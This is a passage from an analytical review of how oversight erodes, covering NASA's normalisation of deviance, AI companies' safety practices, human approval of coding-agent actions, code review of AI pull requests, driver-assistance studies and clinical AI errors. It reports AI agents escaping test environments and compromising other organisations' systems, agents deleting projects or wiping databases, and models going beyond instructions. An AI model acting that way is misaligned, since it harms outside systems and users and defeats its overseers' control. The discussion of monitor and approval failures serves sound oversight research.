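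Individuals can also influence organisations, which learn about risk from what individuals report. Sedlar and colleagues summarise a 2013 study of NASA's records, which found that the number of reported anomalies fell in the years before each shuttle disaster. The study's researchers thought that repairs did not explain most of the fall and that staff had come to see some anomalies as normal. But to a manager, fewer reports would suggest that the shuttle had become safer.

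The same loop could develop around a coding agent without anyone breaking a rule. If developers approve commands without reading them, and little goes wrong, the company will have a long record of successful approvals. A manager might mistake this for evidence that developers checked the commands and found them safe, and then decide that fewer commands need approval.

### What accident cases can establish

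Investigators choose these cases because a disaster followed, which makes it hard to estimate how dangerous normalisation is. Suppose 1,000 teams each accept a known fault and ten later have a disaster. Someone who investigates those ten will find an accepted fault every time, even though 99 per cent of the teams had no disaster. If teams that refused to accept known faults had disasters at the same rate, accepting them would not be a risk factor.

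No one has made that comparison for the shuttle. Its many parts produced anomalies on every mission, and engineers could not have fixed them all before flying again. We know about the two accepted problems that destroyed shuttles, but have no count of the accepted problems that stayed harmless. The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence of safety, since by the rule of three they were compatible with a loss rate of up to one flight in eight. We also can't tell from them which anomaly should have stopped the programme.

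Hindsight makes the choice look easier than it was. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison works only in hindsight, because NASA staff did not believe they were risking a disaster each time. Vaughan's theory is also a little too easy to fit to events. Flights without damage and flights with the expected damage both reassured the engineers. To test the theory, a researcher would need to define in advance what the engineers would have concluded if they were not normalising the damage.

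Vaughan addressed the problem of hindsight mainly by using documents in the National Archives to reconstruct decisions in the order that people made them, with the information they had at the time. This revealed mistakes in the accepted story. For example, the engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves repeatedly recommended flying before then, so managers had not simply overruled their engineers for years.

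The Columbia accident provides some further support, because a similar sequence occurred 17 years later under different leaders. This support is not fully independent, since Vaughan worked on the Columbia board's staff as a researcher and writer. NASA also grounded shuttles for some faults and not for others, which is perhaps more useful evidence. It suggests that how staff classified a fault affected their response, though the faults also differed in how clearly dangerous they were.

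Sedlar and colleagues address the objection that the theory rests on a few famous accidents by reviewing 33 publications on industries such as healthcare, oil, nuclear power, aviation and rail. Common themes included pressure to produce, a lack of bad consequences and people's growing acceptance of risk. But they searched for publications using the theory's own terms, so they were unlikely to find cases where someone had looked for normalisation and seen none. Twenty-one of the publications relied on secondary data, and several of the others were case studies. One person coded all the material, and the resulting model is untested.

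The themes also varied between industries. Growing acceptance of risk appeared in eight of nine publications on process industries, such as oil and chemicals, but only three of 14 on healthcare. The review is good evidence that safety researchers in many fields find the idea useful, but it provides little information about how often normalisation happens or how much danger it adds. Sedlar and colleagues recommend experiments with fictitious scenarios. The near-miss experiments are similar, and they already give some support to the idea that harmless outcomes encourage risk-taking.

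### Claims that AI developers are drifting

Johann Rehberger, who writes about AI security, applies the theory to AI companies and their customers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red). He argues that these companies and customers increasingly let the output of language models trigger consequential actions, although the models do not reliably follow instructions and attackers can manipulate them. This usually causes no harm, so companies decide that "it worked last time" and relax their checks or drop human oversight. In a short post about the essay with the same title, Willison (2025) wonders whether anyone will care about such attacks until one causes conspicuous economic harm.

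Computer security does have a standard against which to measure drift, since software is supposed to check untrusted input before acting on it. Rehberger argues persuasively that many AI products don't meet this standard. His examples include agents that formatted hard drives or wiped a production database. But examples from one period can't show that standards are falling, and his essay doesn't measure how oversight has changed. A company that stops asking for human approval may have become less careful, or it may have introduced a better automatic check.

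In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) identify four mechanisms from Challenger, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. They see the same mechanisms in AI development at the companies that build the most advanced models. The table compares their claims with Vaughan's account of NASA in *System Effects*.

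| Mechanism | NASA | AI developers, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Funding depended partly on meeting the launch schedule | Competition makes safety work look like a delay |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe return supported the belief that the damage was tolerable | Companies treat test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
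| Structural secrecy | Senior reviewers depended on project teams for their information | Safety concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | The internal safety organisation depended on NASA for money and authority | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

These conditions could lead to normalisation, but they don't show that it is happening. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Their evidence for secrecy includes public statements by safety researchers who resigned. Those accounts may well be accurate, but people who resign over safety are a selected group, much like the accidents that investigators choose to study. Drift is also harder to identify in a young industry that started with few agreed standards.

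Some recent behaviour counts against the claim. OpenAI published a report on an incident in July 2026 in which agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised another organisation's systems. Barkett and colleagues cite this report as a sign that the danger is real, but we would also expect a company that still regards such an event as abnormal to publish it. Anthropic likewise disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which its models entered outside systems during tests, and judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

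OpenAI also paused some of its training in August 2026. It paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, this time including its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses are better evidence than the reports, because stopping work is expensive for a company racing its competitors. They show that production pressure does not always keep a company from stopping. However, NASA also stopped flying when a fault was obviously dangerous, and it lost two shuttles to faults that seemed routine. How an AI company responds to small anomalies that keep recurring without causing harm is therefore a harder test.

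Outside evaluators might help with this. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that allow it to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Companies therefore no longer do all of their own checking, although Barkett and colleagues' account might suggest that they do.

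NASA's experience is a reason for caution about such arrangements. Vaughan reports that the agency's external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently, and that safety staff usually heard about a problem only after engineers had defined it as serious. Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than an occasional visitor, but they still depend on the company for access. NASA also made extensive reforms after Challenger, but some of the improvements did not last. A few months of openness at AI companies is too short to show that their standards will hold.

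Barkett and colleagues propose studying how companies revise their published safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, but if they are normalising deviance, the policies should become more permissive after competitors' releases. This would be a useful test, although releases and new safety findings may come so close together that researchers can't separate their effects. It could also miss drift like NASA's, where people followed the launch rules while accepting more and more damage.

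A log of accepted risks would give more direct evidence. For each known anomaly, an evaluator could record the original standard, the company's decision, the reason for it and what happened afterwards, including when nothing did. Later decisions that cited earlier acceptances more often than new tests would be a sign of drift before any disaster. With enough entries, the evaluator could also calculate how often accepted anomalies turn out to be harmless, which can't be done from accident investigations.

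## Records from people supervising AI coding agents

Coding agents log what people approve and refuse, so researchers can study routine supervision as well as the supervision that precedes disasters. Most of this evidence concerns needless approval prompts, although people who review AI-written code also find real faults.

### One dangerous command

The most direct evidence comes from a test that Anthropic reported in August 2026. It was announcing that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code by default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

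Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Testers blocked 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught and 5 per cent of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for testers to detect too.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Desensitisation would produce this pattern, but the decline accounts for few of the misses. If everyone had done as well as the testers who met the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 per cent.

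Most testers, then, would have missed the command even after only a few prompts. In Turan's limited-attention model, a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is far too optimistic for people like these testers. Some testers may have formed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work with agents, which can't be detected from a single session.

### What else could explain the misses

The testers risked little because nobody's work depended on the test environment. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners, and 82 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers would therefore probably catch more than 13.6 per cent of such commands in their own projects. The low stakes explain the decline less well because they were the same throughout. However, testers may have gradually realised that nothing they approved mattered.

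Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. Testers who approve prompts without reading them get through more in an hour. Suppose careful testers always catch 20 per cent of dangerous commands but work slowly, so they see the planted one within their first 50 prompts, while hasty testers always catch 5 per cent and see it after that. The detection rate would then fall from 20 to 5 per cent without anyone becoming less attentive. The vendor could have ruled this out by randomly assigning testers to see the command at, for example, their fifth or sixtieth prompt, and counting those who stopped before reaching it.

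Even a real decline could mean either that the testers became more reluctant to object or that they became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Claude Code users in general refuse 3 per cent of permission prompts. If the testers refused 3 per cent of harmless prompts early on, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.9, which is poor. If it stayed at 0.9 while they became more reluctant to object, their refusals of harmless prompts should have fallen to about 0.5 per cent. If they kept refusing 3 per cent of harmless prompts, their d′ must have fallen to about 0.2, meaning they could hardly tell the two kinds of command apart. Anthropic reports only the responses to the dangerous command, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

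Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its product. That doesn't make the counts wrong. However, clearly dangerous commands may be unusually easy for an automated check to catch. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. It also warned against replacing careful human review with the check for high-stakes infrastructure.

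### An experiment with fewer needless prompts

A smaller experiment did randomly assign people to see more or fewer needless prompts, although that wasn't its main purpose. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

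One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. Another group of 44 saw only ten, because an automated check had let eight of the necessary ones run. Both groups faced the same seven unwanted actions, but the first group saw them among eleven harmless ones and the second among three.

| | 11 harmless prompts | 3 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
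| Average time per prompt | 7.9 s | 12.0 s |

People with fewer harmless prompts spent longer on each prompt but did not block more unwanted actions. The difference in blocking is small enough to be chance, and some of the extra time may be because unwanted requests are harder to judge. This result is weak evidence against the idea that needless prompts make people careless, because answering eleven prompts in under three minutes is very different from a day's work with an agent. The group with fewer harmless prompts may also have assumed that the automated check had already vetted the requests it passed on.

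Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because at least 39 per cent of their prompts involved unwanted actions, whereas each tester saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan also described every action in plain language. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much each of these helped.

### Permission prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. This difference is evidence against the idea that they approve prompts because they defer to the agent on everything.

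People may object to plans more often because they know what they want built, and plans describe the agent's intentions in ordinary words. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, fits this explanation. In it, 65 per cent said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. The gap may also exist because risky commands are rarer.

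Reading a plan is also useful more often than reading a permission prompt. Suppose a user decides whether to read the next request by recalling five past ones, as in the small-sample model, and counts reading as worthwhile whenever they refused the request. The user has a 92 per cent chance of recalling at least one refusal among five plans and a 14 per cent chance among five permission prompts. This user would read most plans and few prompts, even if approving the rare dangerous prompt could do far more harm than approving a bad plan.

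Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be more careful with approval prompts. In the survey, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. The difference was not significant. Code review may not catch a harmful action, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

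Seventy per cent of developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices involving agents approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, since people who delegate more may also follow news about agents more closely, but it evidently isn't enough to make developers careful.

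In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 34 per cent of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, but 77 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. If they do, they are relaxing mainly where mistakes matter less, which is sensible as long as dangerous requests are easy to recognise. However, Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, so either people overestimate how careful they are or the testers were less careful than usual because nothing was at stake.

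### Standing approvals

Many users no longer see some of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover Python or Node, which can run almost any program, so in practice those rules approve nearly everything. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or set Claude Code to stop prompting them about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

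The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users let the agent run everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Needless prompts can weaken oversight even if they don't dull attention, because they give people a reason to switch the prompts off. An experiment that plants a dangerous prompt can't detect this effect, since users who have switched prompts off would never see it.

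Standing approvals can be reasonable for routine commands, but by the rule of three, 300 harmless commands in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 1 per cent. A broad approval also covers commands unlike any of those 300.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users in the manual group may not have approved the harmful action when it happened, because a rule set earlier could have allowed it automatically. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

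### Reviews of AI-written code

Code review is closer to the case of frequent minor errors, because reviewers regularly find real faults in AI-written code. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone usually reviews before it becomes part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records from January to July 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The table compares reviews from the first and last tenths of their experience.

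| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the remaining reviews left comments without a verdict. In the later half of their reviews, 52 per cent of reviewers approved more, but 28 per cent approved less.

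In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approval of AI-written ones rose, so reviewers did not become more lenient about code in general. This comparison covers a wider group of reviewers, only some of whom reviewed both kinds of code.

Habituation to AI-written code could explain the difference, but improvement in the agents could explain it equally well. Their developers updated them during 2025, and teams may have learned which tasks to give them. If the share of AI-written changes that deserved approval had risen from 28 to 42 per cent, a perfect reviewer would have approved changes at the same rates.

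Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because comments fell by 22 per cent and fell most among reviewers whose approvals rose. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on how many faults reviewers find as well as how much effort they make. If approved changes received no comments and every other change received 1.4, the rise in approvals alone would reduce the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, nearly all of the observed fall. Reviewers do comment on some changes they approve, so the rise in approvals would probably explain less in practice, but the decline in comments is weak evidence of reduced effort.

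*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found no sign that reviewers' comments got worse. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these stayed about 17 to 18 words long and were no less specific or varied at the end than at the beginning. The paper also describes the overall rise in approvals as small and says the importance of that rise in practice depends on how many defects got through, which neither paper measured.

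Yu, Jia and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time, and found that experience predicted approval better than time did. The two are hard to separate within one person's reviews because the reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the agents may have improved over the same period. The typical delay between opening a pull request and reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This delay includes waiting time, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading, but the increase may mean that they had become busier.

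Justified trust probably explains at least part of the rise in approvals, because coding agents were improving quickly. To find out whether reviewers also became less attentive, researchers would need to trace defects back to the reviews that let them through. They would have to count critical defects separately, since a reviewer might sensibly stop flagging clumsy names while still catching every change that could lose data.

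### Reports of damaged files

Public reports of damage show what was happening when supervision failed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents misusing file access, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). Most of the 105 therefore do not show people overlooking danger in a prompt they were shown. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. This user may have been paying close attention when they turned off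 the protection.

The study attributes automatic approval to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session, which is plausible. But like accident investigations, these reports leave out cases in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how much riskier automatic approval is.

In the reports that show when users noticed the problem, 83 per cent noticed immediately, 10 per cent found out later and about 8 per cent remained unaware. Operators who don't learn of a problem have no reason to start checking more.

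### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Some companies have concluded that asking people to approve every action doesn't work. In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told the technology news site The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web reported his remarks in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

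Brandwine compared them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day and, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency. He called this the normalisation of deviance, but his example is closer to the cry-wolf effect, since the engineers Vaughan studied were still paying attention. The hospital evidence is less clear than his example suggests, because the larger video study found no effect of recent needless alarms. Anthropic's test better supports his claim that performance falls quickly, although most of its testers did poorly from the start.

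Amazon's alternative is to set firm limits on what agents can do and to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for the results. Each agent has its own identity in Amazon's logs, which record whom it was acting for. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Brandwine said that people still make the decisions, but that Amazon wants to use their strengths instead of making them decide the same thing repeatedly. Amazon sells a tool for enforcing such limits, so it, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the argument.

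Amazon still uses human approval. Guidance from AWS, its cloud business, lets agents read data on their own but recommends a human reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for actions such as deleting data or moving money. Earlier in 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon says that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

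A senior engineer who examines a few important changes a day is in a very different position from a developer who clicks through a hundred prompts. But if junior engineers use AI for most of their code, the sign-off rule could lead to the same repeated approval that Brandwine warns about.

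## Evidence from driver assistance and clinical AI

Partially automated cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. This is much like supervising an AI agent, except that the driver may have only seconds to react. Researchers can film the same driver for weeks, so they have better data on attention than a log of approvals, which doesn't show whether a developer was looking at the screen. Doctors who check AI-written drafts have more time than drivers, and researchers have tested them by planting errors in the drafts.

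### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lend people cars fitted with cameras. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports on ten people who used a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, as they had been at the start. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. (These are corrected figures, which IIHS published after it found errors in its coding of the video.)

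*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from this group and added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table shows how much of their motorway driving time they spent on distracting activities, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
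| Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Hours analysed with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours analysed with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with the automation than without it, but within a month they were more distracted with it. The evidence that distraction rose with exposure is weak, because the increase was statistically significant only in group B, whose later figure comes from little more than half an hour of driving by ten people. Most of their extra distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities, and they used electronic devices less than before.

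Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. These nine drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours each in the first two weeks, while drivers in the other groups averaged less than 20 minutes over the whole month. Group C may have gone through the same change in the first few days, which a two-week average would not show. But the groups also differed in other ways. Volvo had updated the software twice by the time group C took part, and the researchers had chosen these drivers by different criteria and emphasized the system's benefits more when training them.

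Drivers also decided when to use Pilot Assist, and all three groups used it less in the second fortnight. If the most cautious drivers stopped using it, average distraction would rise even though nobody had become less careful. Reagan and colleagues think something like this probably exaggerated the change in their original group.

### Learning to satisfy the reminders

Many cars remind drivers to pay attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people responded to such reminders during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. The car monitored their attention by checking for slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

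| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

First-stage reminders ended about 0.4 seconds sooner in the fourth week, and drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner afterwards. Habituation alone should have made them respond more slowly, so they seem to have learned how long they could ignore the car and what would end a reminder. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, likewise argues in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

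It is less clear whether the drivers spent less time watching the road. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9. They also spent 9 points more time looking away from both the road and the car's display, but 8 points less looking at the display, so the time they spent looking at the road can hardly have changed. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only during reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them, so attention during the rest of the drive could have changed differently. The fall in lockouts is also weak evidence about drivers in general, because one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

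About half of the first-stage reminders were needless, because the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers looked at the display to read the reminders, so the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 per cent before a first-stage reminder to 56 per cent during it. At the rate in week four, someone driving at 60 miles an hour would get a reminder about every three minutes.

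Permission prompts from a coding agent have a similar weakness. The agent receives the same approval whether or not the developer has read the command, so a developer can get faster at answering prompts without supervising any better.

### Looking at a hazard without acting

None of these month-long studies staged a serious failure, so they measured how drivers behaved but not what they missed. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments by Volvo researchers that did stage one. On a test track in Sweden, participants spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed another one. The automation seemed highly reliable, but the researchers were simulating it with the help of a safety driver in the back seat. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a balloon car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead, and the test car did not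 brake or give a warning.

Of the 76 drivers who faced this hazard, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road, and the researchers had told them that the system had limits and that they might need to intervene. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same drivers and found that requiring hands on the wheel made no difference to their response. Ninety-five per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

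Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, they rated their trust after the event, and some may have rated it highly because that helped explain why they had done nothing. Their earlier behaviour is better evidence. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the preceding half-hour, which found that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead, although they were looking at the object when they hit it.

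This experiment shows that people can miss a serious failure in plain view, but it can't show that exposure to reliable automation was the cause, because every driver met the hazard after 30 minutes. To test the effect of exposure, the researchers would have needed another group that met it after two or three minutes. With 76 drivers, the 95 per cent interval for the crash rate is also fairly wide, at 19 to 39 per cent.

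The result still suggests that, in AI oversight, getting an operator to look at a dangerous action isn't enough. Grigorev saw the message about the destroy command and let the command run because it seemed logical. Like the drivers who crashed, he had the warning in front of him but did not realise he needed to act.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes both the operator's behaviour and the car's design.

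The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

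Many uneventful trips may well have made the operator careless, but one crash can't establish that. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, so her attention didn't gradually fade during the drive. We would need to compare recordings of her early and later trips to tell whether she had once been more careful. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos.

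False alarms also contributed to the danger because of how the engineers responded to them. Uber was concerned that its software would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. When the software detected an emergency, it therefore held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. In Tempe, the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact and sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before.

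Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because by then the car would have had to brake harder than Uber's settings allowed, but it might have reduced the speed of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the event.

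In terms of signal detection theory, Uber had raised its software's threshold for braking and relied on the operator to handle any emergency the software was slow to act on. Designers of AI agents face the same choice when they reduce needless prompts. Uber later phased out the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

### Whether small faults keep drivers watchful

Reagan's and Mueller's groups published journal versions of these studies in 2025, but the cars were 2017 Volvos and 2020 Teslas. Many newer systems track the driver's eyes and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. A 2026 simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that people reacted to hazards later when using this kind of automation than when driving manually. It compared driving modes, so it doesn't show whether the delay grows with experience.

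Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of experience in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Across two simulator studies, 45 people made the same 25-minute drive home through a city five times, a day or two apart. They had a tablet for videos and quizzes, and the car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds. In one study, the automation was highly reliable. In the other, it sometimes met situations it could not handle and gave the driver four seconds' notice to take over. Both studies also examined silent failures, in which the system appeared to be working but did not respond properly to the traffic.

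The announced limits kept drivers' trust closer to the level the system warranted, sustained their monitoring and improved their interventions. This is some of the best evidence for the alertness prediction, because it covers repeated use over more than a week. However, Nkusi and colleagues call how drivers responded to silent failures alarming, even with the eye-tracking system. The comparison is also between two separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain part of the result.

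Drivers have to take over when the system announces a limit, but they can ignore a minor error such as brief, needless braking. Announced limits could also have taught drivers to wait for a warning, a possibility the researchers considered beforehand. Similarly, an AI agent that asks for help when it is unsure might keep its operator involved, but the operator could come to assume that it will always ask when it needs help.

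Evidence on needless braking comes mainly from interviews. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance systems about when and why the systems switched off. Some users turned the automation off after sudden needless braking or erratic steering, and some stopped using it for a while. Many also described taking over because they expected it to fail, which suggests they were watching. But Nordhoff recruited them through online forums and groups, where enthusiasts are probably common, and did not measure their attention. Drivers who switch the system off also no longer have to supervise it, so these accounts are weak evidence of how carefully people watch when they keep it on.

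In the 2025 simulator study described earlier, drivers watched more during a failure but relaxed as soon as it ended. Small faults may therefore need to recur to have a lasting effect. No study in this section varied the number of small, unannounced faults and then tested drivers with a serious one.

Drivers seem to respond faster to severe faults than to mild ones. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simulated car that drifted off course at different rates. People took longer to react when the drift was slower. This is reassuring only for failures that look severe, and a destructive command may not look severe. The simulated car also failed in every trial, so participants had good reason to watch for failures.

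### Errors in clinical AI

Doctors often miss errors in AI-written text even when they have time to read it. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, had 20 primary care doctors answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited.

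Wrong advice can also mislead specialists reading images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent.

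Both experiments show that clinicians miss errors, but neither shows that using AI made them less careful over time. Low editing rates are weak evidence of carelessness, as are high approval rates for coding agents, because a doctor should leave a good draft alone. To show a decline, researchers would have to plant equally serious errors early and late in a doctor's use of the tool.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for detecting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have come to depend on the tool, but the study did not assign exposure at random, so changes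 in patients or workload could also have contributed. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which may differ from how well they check its output.

None of these three studies tested whether minor errors affect how well doctors catch critical ones. A clinic could adapt the experiment proposed earlier for AI agents, using clumsy phrases as the minor errors and a wrong dose as the critical one.

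## Trials of ways to keep attention on serious failures

People can look straight at a serious error and still not act on it, as the Volvo drivers and the doctors with faulty AI drafts did. Hospitals, data-labelling firms and AI researchers have therefore tried changing how often systems interrupt people, what people see and what they must do before approving something. A good remedy helps people catch more of the serious failures without taking too much time or causing too many false alarms, but few trials measured all three effects.

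### Fewer interruptions

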